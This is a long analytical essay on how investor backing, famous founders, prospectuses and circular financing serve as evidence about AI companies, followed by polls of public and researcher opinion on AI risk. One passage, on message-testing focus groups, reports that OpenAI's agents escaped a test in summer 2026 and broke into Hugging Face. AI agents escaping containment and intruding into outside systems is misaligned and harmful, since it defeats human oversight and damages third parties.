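Economists have used prices to test whether outsiders treat an investor's backing as a signal of quality they can't observe. Megginson and Weiss studied initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. The company knows more about itself than the buyers do, so buyers want a discount, and the shares typically rise on the first day of trading. If a backer can vouch that the price is fair, the discount should shrink.

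Buyers have reason to believe such a backer only if the backer has a reputation to lose, that reputation is worth more than the backer could gain from a single false assurance, and the backing is expensive enough that weak companies can't simply buy it. Megginson and Weiss argue that venture capitalists meet all three conditions, since they repeatedly bring companies to market and take large stakes in return for their money.

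To test this, they took 320 venture-backed companies that went public between January 1983 and September 1987. They matched each with a company without venture backing in the same industry whose offering was as close as possible in size.

| | Venture-backed | Not venture-backed |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise on the first day | 7.1% | 11.9% |
| Fee to the banks that sold the shares | 7.4% | 8.2% |
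| Other costs of the offering | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Share of the first-day value that the company kept | 84% | 80% |
| Share of the offering held by large institutions soon afterwards | 42.3% | 22.2% |

The backed companies were also younger, averaging 8.6 years old compared with 12.2 for those without backing. Venture capitalists sold an average of only 8% of their holdings in the offering, so they stood to lose if the price was too high.

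But the result for first-day rises depends on the comparison group. When Megginson and Weiss used all 991 unbacked companies above a minimum price and offering size, the average rise was 7.6%, which is not significantly different from the 7.1% for venture-backed companies. They reply that about half of those unbacked companies were in industries with no venture-backed offerings. Ljungqvist argues in *IPO underpricing, wealth losses and the curious role of venture capitalists* that first-day rises alone can mislead, because founders differ in how much they have to gain from a higher offer price. Using data from the 1980s and 1990s, Ljungqvist measured how much wealth founders lost through low offer prices and found that venture backing made no difference.

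If venture backing reassures buyers at all, it reassures them about the price of the shares. A venture capitalist who helps sell overpriced shares to pension funds will have trouble selling them shares in the next company. Her reputation suffers much less when a start-up she backed early misses a bold forecast, because people expect most start-ups to fail. Her reputation therefore gives buyers some reason to trust the share price, but little reason to believe that AGI is three years away.

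Backers other than venture funds can also raise a company's valuation. Stuart, Hoang and Hybels (1999), in *Interorganizational Endorsements And The Performance Of Entrepreneurial Ventures*, studied biotechnology companies that all had venture money already, and found that those with prominent business partners or corporate shareholders went public sooner and at higher valuations. *Building a Name*, an account of the study from Stuart's business school, Chicago Booth, reports a sample of 301 companies and a much larger effect for companies about which little was known. Invitron went public when it was less than three years old, with the chemical company Monsanto as a shareholder. The researchers' model predicted that Monsanto's involvement would raise Invitron's market value by 91%. For Cytogen, which was six years old and had a shareholder of similar standing, the predicted gain was less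 than 1%.

These are predictions from a statistical model, and nobody can observe what Invitron would have been worth without Monsanto. A large partner also brings laboratories, sales staff and experience with regulators, and it may have chosen a company that was already better. Stuart and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the partner's status, but the rest could come from practical help.

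### What founders give up

Hsu (2004), in *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, compared funding offers made to the same start-up at about the same time. Good investors may choose good companies, but this comparison meant that differences in the companies' quality could not explain the results. Hsu surveyed start-ups that had applied to a business programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and found 51 that had received more than one offer in their first professional funding round, with 148 offers in total.

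Only 43% of these founders took the offer that valued their company most highly. Founders' odds of accepting an offer were about three times as high when the investor had more experience in the industry. Reputable investors also paid 10–14% less for their shares. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* describes one company that accepted a valuation of $12.5 million from a fund with 33 past deals in its field, rather than a higher offer from a bidder with nine.

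Founders may have accepted lower prices to get an investor's advice and introductions as well as its reputation. Hsu found that they were also more likely to accept investors they rated highly for contacts and help with recruitment. Most of the deals date from 1998 to 2000, when investors were competing to fund internet companies and founders with several offers could turn down money. Even so, founders who accept a lower price from a respected investor evidently expect something valuable in return.

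### Nobel laureates as a signal

Scientists can have a similar effect on prices. Higgins, Stephan and Thursby (2011), in *Conveying quality and value in emerging industries*, studied biotechnology companies that went public in two periods. Companies with an affiliated Nobel laureate raised $24 million more than the others in the earlier period, but the difference was not significant in the later one.

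*Conveying Quality and Value in Emerging Industries* (Higgins, Stephan and Thursby, 2008), the working paper that preceded this article, reports that 8 of 44 companies had a laureate between 1989 and 1992, and 7 of 46 did between 1996 and 2000. Many companies in the 1989–1992 group had no product in the last stage of clinical testing, and their prospectuses, which describe a share offering to buyers, often read like grant applications. The researchers argue that laureates didn't need to do the company's research, because their presence suggested to investors that somebody able to judge the science had looked at it.

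By the late 1990s, companies were typically older and had more patents and more drugs in trials, so investors could look at those instead. This fits what Stuart and colleagues found about young companies. But the $24 million estimate rests on only eight companies, and laureates may have joined companies that were already more promising. The study also measures what investors paid, not whether the laureates' companies went on to produce better drugs.

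### AI laboratories without a product

If famous names matter most when outsiders have little else to go on, they should matter a lot in AI, where researchers now raise huge sums before they have anything to sell. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory founded in late 2025 that wants to train AI with less data and computing power, had raised $1 billion by October 2026. Its new valuation of $6 billion was four times its January valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). It had no product and no paying customers (Rojas, 2026, *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*).

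In July, Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*, described a researcher in talks to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a company that didn't yet have a name. In December, Jeff Dean, previously Google's chief scientist, announced $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which aims to use AI on hard problems in science and engineering. EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* puts the founding team at 43 people. These sums are far from typical. Discovery Loop raised, in cash, 48 times the median valuation of an AI start-up at the seed stage, usually its first substantial round, which was $25 million in the six months to April 2026, according to Carta's data in Walker's *Real VC Round Benchmarks Seed Through Series B* (2026).

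Investors could value Flapping Airplanes at $6 billion and still think it will almost certainly fail. If success would make it worth $300 billion and failure would leave nothing, $6 billion is a fair price at a 2% chance of success. On the same assumptions, January's valuation of about $1.5 billion implied a 0.5% chance. Investors may have raised their estimate of the odds in the nine months after January, or they may have kept the same estimate and imagined a larger prize. The valuation alone is not enough to tell which. A bigger company might also buy the laboratory for its staff, which would return some of the money even if the research failed.

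The number of investors is not very informative either. More than 200 individuals joined the round for Discovery Loop, which described it as oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than it wanted. If many of them invested because Dean was in charge or because two well-known venture firms, Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures, were leading the round, they were following others' judgement and added little of their own. Discovery Loop also says it has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops since August, but outsiders can't tell whether that is impressive without knowing what each loop improved and by how much.

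A famous researcher's involvement is better evidence about an AI company than a Nobel laureate's was about a biotechnology company. Dean will run Discovery Loop, whereas a laureate might only have advised a company. Dean's record is good evidence that Discovery Loop will do competent work and attract able staff, but weaker evidence that any particular approach to automating science will succeed, since excellent researchers have often disagreed about which to pursue.

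### Does the AI label attract money?

Some companies have attracted interest as AI companies without using much AI. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European companies that others had classified as AI start-ups. In about 40% of them, it found no evidence that AI mattered to what the company offered. Websites that track start-ups had often applied the label, and founders may have had no reason to correct it, but newspapers reported the finding as if two-fifths of the founders had lied.

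Two recent sources disagree about whether AI start-ups raise more money than others. Sudarmaji (2026), in *Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups?*, compared 1,156 AI start-ups with 1,694 others and found that they do not. The AI companies had raised an average of $115.18 million in their latest round, compared with $117.98 million for the others. After adjusting for age, number of employees, market size and industry, Sudarmaji estimated that AI companies raised $0.89 million more, a difference far from statistically significant. He concludes that AI has become too common to impress investors.

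In 2025, Carta found that the median valuation of AI companies was 38% higher than that of other companies at Series A, the round that usually follows the seed stage. At Series E and later, it was 193% higher, or almost three times as high. AI companies also raised more money at every stage from Series A onward.

Carta's figures are more believable than Sudarmaji's. He took his data from Kaggle, a website where anyone can post a dataset, and doesn't identify the dataset or say who compiled it. His companies are spread almost evenly across eight stages, from the earliest funding to a stock market listing, although many start-ups fail or are sold before listing. The 15 industries also have similar shares of the funding, from 5.6% for e-commerce to 8.1% for social media. Randomly generated practice data would look much like this. The totals don't agree, since his table of funding stages contains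 924 AI companies and 1,809 others. He also adjusts for the number of employees, which could hide a real premium because companies use the money they raise to hire people.

Carta's comparison covers only companies that use its software, and it doesn't adjust for growth or for the cost of computing. AI companies may get higher valuations because their sales are growing faster rather than because of the AI label. To isolate the label's effect, researchers would have to show investors the same business plan with and without the word "AI".

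*Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, a 2026 study of AI washing in China, compares companies' statements with their later spending. It flags a company if its talk about AI is among the most intense 30% in its industry that quarter and its real investment over the next four quarters is no higher than the industry median. This is a sensible way to find companies that talk more than they act, but it can't measure how common exaggeration is. If talk and investment were unrelated, the rule would flag about 15% of companies (30% × 50%) even if all of them told the truth. It could also flag an honest company whose investment takes two years to begin.

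### Prosecutions for AI washing

AI washing means exaggerating or inventing the use of AI to attract investors or customers. In serious cases it is fraud. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40 million. He had told investors that Nate's AI could complete purchases on almost any shopping website without human help. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and workers in the Philippines were making the purchases by hand.

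A year earlier, in June 2024, prosecutors had charged Ilit Raz, the founder of Joonko. The company had raised at least $21 million and said it used AI to help employers find candidates from underrepresented groups. The authorities alleged that Raz had invented customers and revenue and given an investor forged bank statements and contracts. AI was part of the sales pitch, but the main allegations would have amounted to fraud in any industry.

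If the charges are true, professional investors with access to private information missed deceptions they could have found. Nate's investors, for example, could have asked to watch the system handle a few hundred purchases. Backing is therefore imperfect evidence even for claims about what a product does today. But two prosecutions can't show how common such deception is. The two companies together raised about $61 million, while start-ups on Carta raised nearly $120 billion in 2025 alone.

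Prosecutors also have little power over the most ambitious claims. They can charge a founder who falsely says her software already works without people. But if she says it will outthink everyone by 2030, they would have to prove that she doesn't believe it or that she lied about the evidence. A founder can therefore impress investors at little legal risk by exaggerating what her software will do in the future.

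### What companies say when buyers can sue

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public has to file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company over a false statement about something important in this document, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares may also have to pay, unless they can show they checked with reasonable care. The same false statement would be much less risky in a blog post or an interview, because investors who sue for fraud generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

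US law shields listed companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but this protection doesn't cover initial public offerings (IPOs). In *Omnicare* (2015), however, the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement isn't a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. The company can still be liable if leaving out facts makes the opinion misleading.

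Anthropic's filings of October and November 2026 deserve more trust than its advertising. Infobae reported in October that, according to the filing, Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Someone with the company's records could check this figure more easily than the claim that AI "leads" a quarter of its research, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the thinking Claude did.

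In the amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It added that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. A reader who saw only a headline about the threshold could easily have missed that distinction. The company may have been so careful because it feared lawsuits, though it may also have had other reasons to be precise.

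The same law makes warnings in a prospectus less informative. Buyers can sue if a company leaves out an important risk, but they are unlikely to sue if it lists one that never materialises, so lawyers advise companies to mention even remote dangers. A warning of catastrophe in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that the company thinks catastrophe is likely, even though the prospectus is strong evidence of last year's revenue. Companies that raise money privately, such as Flapping Airplanes, don't have to publish a prospectus.

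### Money that goes in a circle

An investment and the sales it funds can also seem to confirm each other. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker can report $10 billion in sales, and the AI company can point to a famous backer and a large new data centre. Both transactions look like evidence of demand, even though no outside customer has paid for anything. Because the chip maker's own money funded the sales, they are not a second, independent endorsement of AI.

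In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and that this made trouble in one area more likely to spread, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank thought that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls, and that they depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

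Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers, and the practice can be sound. In the example, the AI company does get the chips. If it uses them to sell services to hospitals and banks, money comes in from outside and the investment has paid for something useful. If those customers don't appear, the chip maker loses both its investment and its sales. The Bank is warning about that danger to the financial system. Its warning doesn't imply that AI works less well than its makers say, because people who borrow too much to build a useful technology can still be ruined.

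### The investors' reply

Investors can answer that critics misunderstand their job, which is to pay for experiments whose results nobody knows. *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (Funk, 2019) quotes three Harvard professors who wrote that chances of success are "low, extremely skewed, and unknowable until an investment is made". Funk thinks this view encourages people to pursue ideas without much economic analysis. He recommends asking who already uses a technology, what those customers think of it, and whether it costs less or does more than the alternatives.

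Funk's questions would probably have exposed Nate, and they are easy to ask. They are less useful for a laboratory trying a new way to train AI, because it has no customers to ask. If investors always waited for the evidence Funk asks for, some of it would never exist, so the reply is a good defence of venture capital. But an investor who funds an experiment because nobody knows the result is not vouching for the result, which is a good reason not to cite a funding round as evidence that a founder is right.

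Investors can also point to revenue, which now supports part of the valuations. Funk called venture investment a poor indicator of innovativeness and warned that start-ups were losing record amounts. Uber, one of his main examples, has since become profitable, so large early losses don't prove that a business will fail. Anthropic now has billions in revenue but also a huge net loss, so anyone who buys its shares is still relying on future growth.

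Revenue is much better evidence for some claims about AI than for others. A company that keeps paying for Claude has presumably found that it does useful work, and those payments are better evidence of its usefulness than a venture investor's hopes. But the company does not have to judge whether the next models will surpass all human experts or escape human control, and it would probably pay the same amount whatever it believed about either.

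## Opinion surveys: what the public believes and whom it trusts

More Americans think AI is bad for society than think it is good, and about three-quarters have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. This distrust counts against the claim that the companies have persuaded the public to fear AI, though perhaps less than it first seems to, because people can believe a warning from someone they distrust.

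### Who answers, and which answers they can give

Pollsters recruit a probability sample by choosing people at random, for example by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, often for a small reward. Pollsters can weight an opt-in sample until it has the right proportions of women, graduates and pensioners, but weighting doesn't correct for any members who click answers without reading them. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, mentions an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". When Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

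Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all with probability samples. Three offered a middle answer: Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The other two did not: a telephone survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and an Ipsos survey for ABC News and the Washington Post, summarised in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

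| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Concern or excitement about more AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | More harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 18% | 35% |
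| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | None |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | None |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row regardless of the wording, but the size of the gap depends on it. Pew found almost six worried people for each excited one, while Ipsos found about four who say "bad" for every three who say "good".

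Much of the difference comes from whether a survey offers a middle answer. Gallup offered one and Ipsos did not. The negative share was 18 points higher in the Ipsos survey, and the positive share was 33 points higher. If the same people had answered both surveys, nearly two-thirds of those who left the middle would have said "good". This is only a rough guide, because the surveys asked different questions five months apart, but it suggests that many Americans who see both sides lean slightly in AI's favour, which Pew's 9% does not show. However, people with strong feelings are mostly hostile. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

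A checklist question gives a milder impression. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens to tick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. The most common choices were "cautious" (54%), "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%). Someone who is cautious about AI may just want to see how it turns out.

People's answers also change from one interview to the next. Annenberg questioned 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 0 means the first answer doesn't help predict the second and 1 means it predicts it perfectly. Most people therefore have an opinion of some kind, but a fair number seem to work it out when asked.

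### Whether worry is growing

Most surveys measure opinion on AI at only one point in time, according to Our World in Data, the research site that published Roser's comparison. Pew has one of the longer series. The survey company SSRS (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. In 2021 Pew introduced the question with a definition of AI and referred to "computer programs", so the change in wording may explain a little of the rise.

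Gallup's series starts later and shows smaller changes. The share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026. The apparent trend therefore depends on the starting year, since the 2026 figure is eight points higher than in 2025 but almost the same as in 2023. The rise is clearest among adults under 30, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

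In December 2026, Lenta.ru's *Больше половины американцев назвали ИИ вредным для человечества* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 52% of Americans called AI bad for humanity, up from 47% "in August". The article linked the rise to recent failures in transport and banking systems. But Futurism had reported the same 47% from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults in August 2025. If Lenta.ru was using that poll, the rise happened over sixteen months, and recent failures are a poor explanation for most of that period.

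Pew's newest survey, of 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October, also found that opinion had become more negative during 2026. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park et al., 2026) reports that more people thought AI was moving too fast. More also expected it to harm the environment and schools over the next twenty years, and young adults accounted for much of that increase. In February, 63% had already said AI was advancing too quickly, while 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

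### Fear of extinction

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

Four months earlier, YouGov (2026) had asked Americans whether they agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher who co-founded MIRI, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. YouGov concluded that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat, whereas Roser concluded from Quinnipiac's figures that most believe it poses an existential risk.

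The September warnings came between the two polls, and the samples differ, but the questions alone could produce most of the gap. Quinnipiac measured concern about a possibility, while YouGov measured belief in a near-certainty. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned and tell YouGov that she disagrees with Yudkowsky. Neither pollster asked how likely people think extinction is.

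People rarely bring up AI risk unprompted. In an earlier British survey, researchers asked adults to name, without a list, the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear weapons with 42% and pandemics with 37%. Only 9% named AI, about as many as named natural disasters.

Assent means accepting an idea when an interviewer supplies it, and salience means thinking of it unaided. Even someone who has never worried about AI can hear the word "survival", remember a film and a headline, and honestly answer "somewhat concerned". The British question was much more demanding, because respondents had to think of AI themselves and give it one of three places that could have gone to climate change, war or disease. The two surveys also differ in country and date, so subtracting 9 from 73 wouldn't give a meaningful measure,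 but those differences alone can't explain so large a gap.

Salience usually predicts behaviour better than assent does. People write to politicians and change their votes over issues they think about without being prompted, and few American voters named AI as their main concern in November 2026. Assent still matters once an issue reaches the agenda. A politician who proposes AI safety rules will meet little public resistance, since 86% of respondents told Quinnipiac that companies should meet independent safety standards even if this slows development.

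YouGov's open-ended interviews in 2026 fall between the two kinds of question because the interviewer raised the subject of AI but no particular danger. When YouGov asked Americans what they wanted AI companies to know, it found 13 themes, including long-term existential risk, privacy, work and the environment. In Britain, 32% of the people YouGov interviewed mentioned misuse and online harms such as scams and deepfakes.

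### People misusing AI, and AI acting alone

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse by humans was chosen by 52% and autonomous agents by 33%. Respondents who feared both had to pick one, so the share who fear AI acting by itself could be higher than 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

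People also worry about everyday harms. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas over ten years, splitting the areas between its spring and summer surveys. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative effect and 6% a positive one. Children's online safety (61% negative) and jobs (58%) came next. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%).

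People can hold any of these views without believing that superintelligence is possible. They already know about data breaches and chatbots, and they have heard that AI helps discover drugs. The result for medicine also shows that the public accepts at least one of the industry's promises.

### Britain and other countries

In Britain, public worry about AI centres on work. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects and that one in five expected civil unrest. Nearly six in ten agreed with Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years.

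*More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reports the results of the King's survey, which questioned 2,000 people in April. While 41% agreed that AI has more disadvantages than advantages, only 24% agreed that it is positive for humanity. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed with each statement. Some people agree with almost anything a poll puts to them, but the survey included both positive and negative statements about AI, so this habit can't explain the whole result.

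The United States is among the more worried countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 50% of people in both the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea and a median of 34%. South Koreans use the same American chatbots and can read about the same warnings, so chatbots and warnings alone don't make a country fearful. Their news, politics and labour market may matter as much.

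### Trust in company leaders and scientists

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21% had some. Another 29% did not trust them much, and 45% did not trust them at all. Gallup found a similar level of trust in businesses in general, with 27% trusting them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20% in a year. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes similar distrust of technology executives on both sides of the Atlantic.

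Many American voters already distrusted technology executives in August 2023. Public Citizen, a campaign group that favours regulation, lists a poll from that month in which 82% of them said they did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. We can't use that poll to tell whether trust has since risen or fallen, because it asked a different question. People can believe what an executive tells them and still want someone outside the company to check its work.

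Quinnipiac's question doesn't define "trust," so people who distrust Altman and Amodei may doubt their honesty, their competence, or their concern for others. Only doubts about honesty bear directly on whether people believe what company leaders say.

Walter and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated AI scientists below climate scientists and below scientists in general. The gap was largest on prudence, meaning whether scientists take enough care to avoid unintended consequences. People can therefore think an AI researcher is both brilliant and reckless, and those who do might well listen to her when she says that the work is dangerous.

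In a 2025/26 survey of attitudes to science and technology by the UK government department DSIT, 73% of adults thought scientists should take an active role in informing policy debates. 75% were comfortable with the public sector using data to uncover patterns and trends, compared with 54% who were comfortable with businesses doing so. Speakers with university posts may therefore have an advantage over those with company posts, even if having "AI" in their job title reduces that advantage.

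### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to respond to the statement and explain their answers. This time 31% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of roughly 330 people who disagreed. Some gave more than one reason, and some gave none that fitted a category.

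| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will control AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Most of these people objected to something other than the existence of the risk. Many thought the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was excessive. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Such a person might still support safety tests. About 7% of everyone in the survey (23% of the 31%) said outright that AI would not cause extinction, though others may have thought so without writing it down.

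Those who said "not yet" often judged future AI by the products they knew. One respondent couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably. Another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, and said it still hadn't happened 39 years later. The second respondent had a fair point about the record of such predictions. The Siri argument is much weaker now, because AI in 2026 can do far more than take dictation, and some people who made that argument in 2023 may have changed their minds.

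Suspicion of the people behind the statement was not among the recurring themes, although critics were already making the marketing argument. Few members of the public may have heard that argument, and respondents may have kept to the question, which was about the statement rather than who had signed it.

### Whether the public believes the industry

The British trade magazine *Computing* argues in *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* that AI companies set out to frighten investors into paying for their models and accidentally frightened everyone else, because "we all heard it, loud and clear on every channel". The essay *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What to Do About It*, written from inside the field, blames leading companies for comparing AI to nuclear weapons to make it seem powerful. It argues that a significant fraction of the public took them seriously and now thinks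 AI could end the world.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Those shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% must have been in both groups. For nearly half the country, then, the worry is unlikely to come from taking company leaders at their word.

But the companies could have frightened these people without winning their trust. If a tobacco executive admits that cigarettes kill, even people who think he is a crook will believe him, because he seems to be speaking against his own interest. Critics who accept the marketing argument would deny that an AI executive's warning is against his interest, but most of the public may never have considered that argument. Distrust can also make a danger seem worse, because a powerful machine is more alarming in the hands of someone you think is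 dishonest.

People also hear the companies' message from others. Someone who hears a warning from Hinton, a news presenter or a relative may not know whether an executive said it first. Low trust in company leaders therefore rules out only the simplest version of the view, in which the public admires them and believes whatever they say.

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, provides a small piece of more direct evidence. In July and August 2026, it ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women listened to arguments for AI safety rules. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants in the first round heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

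For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test that summer and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and Engagious says the new version was much more persuasive. Both groups also disbelieved many of the optimistic claims about health, food and the economy that Engagious tested.

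This suggests that people give more weight to an event than to a famous name, but the evidence is thin. Engagious gives no figures for either round. It also made other changes to the script at the same time, such as adding a passage admitting that the risk sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not be the only reason the script did better. The firm also found the kind of result it was looking for, a message that wins support for regulation.

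Pollsters seem not to have asked whether people think company leaders mean their warnings about AI. Commentators disagree about whether they do. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, calls the warnings partly fundraising and partly ego, while the head of a consultancy reports that some executives are sincerely worried. Pollsters could find out what the public thinks by asking whether leaders who warn about AI mostly believe what they say, mostly want to attract money or mostly want to influence the law. If most people chose money and were still afraid of AI, the industry's warnings would be a much less likely source of their fear.

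The nearest published result comes from an American survey about news coverage of AI. Only 21% thought the coverage exaggerated AI, while 36% thought it underplayed AI and another 36% thought it was about right. So only a minority shares the critics' complaint about hype, at least when it comes to journalists.

Agreeing with an executive's statement doesn't show that a person trusts the executive. YouGov's spring poll found that 65% of Americans agreed with Google's Pichai that AI will open up ways of doing things that nobody can imagine today, and 54% agreed with Altman that it will change jobs as earlier technologies did. Altman's statement is meant to reassure, but people who worry about AI may agree with it because of what they know about tractors and computers.

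### What the figures say about causes

Surveys can show which opinions go together without showing why. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, but it could just as easily be that people who dislike AI avoid it, or that heavy users have jobs in which it helps them.

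Knowledge of AI also has no simple relationship to attitudes toward it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that just under half could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans. Learning about this ability might frighten the rest. But in the Annenberg survey, heavy users of AI had also heard the most about it, and they were the least negative.

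Comparing polls before and after an event is a little better, because it can at least show whether opinion shifted after the event. Between Quinnipiac's polls of March and September 2026, the heads of all the leading AI companies called for slower development. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% to 53%, a change too small to be meaningful. If executives' warnings strongly influenced public opinion, the September poll should have shown it. But worry about daily life differs from worry about extinction, and Quinnipiac reported no earlier figure for extinction to show whether that fear had grown.

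In Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to a new data centre in people's own area rose from 49% in the spring of 2026 to 61% in the summer, a change too large to be chance. Growing fear of AI in general doesn't explain the rise, because the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. Electricity bills, local campaigns and news coverage are all plausible causes, but Annenberg didn't ask questions that could distinguish between them.

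## Surveys of AI researchers: how far they agree, and how they differ from the public

AI researchers expect more good from AI than the public does, but they disagree widely about whether it could end humanity. News reports rarely show the extent of this disagreement. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), for example, covers one person's estimate. Surveys can show how unusual such an estimate is, and they have an advantage over open letters such as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) because survey organisers usually report how many people they asked.

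### The 5% estimate

The most quoted figure comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers three times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the latest survey, from October 2023. In that survey, 2,778 people who had published in at least one of six leading conferences and journals responded, up from 738 in 2022.

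*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered a survey question about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question covered both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, but many news reports described the result as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

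The mean (16.2%) is three times the median (5%) because some people gave very high numbers. The lower half averaged at most 5%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27.4%. A large group was therefore much more worried than the median suggests.

Researchers' estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in several ways, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. For the wording that produced the 51.4% figure, the median must have been at least 10%. An Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI will "kill all humans" at "more than 10%" is therefore not far from what many researchers said in 2023, although that claim is narrower because it leaves out disempowerment.

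Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part after reading the questions. He said that many had an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at every task. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could be used to support alarm.

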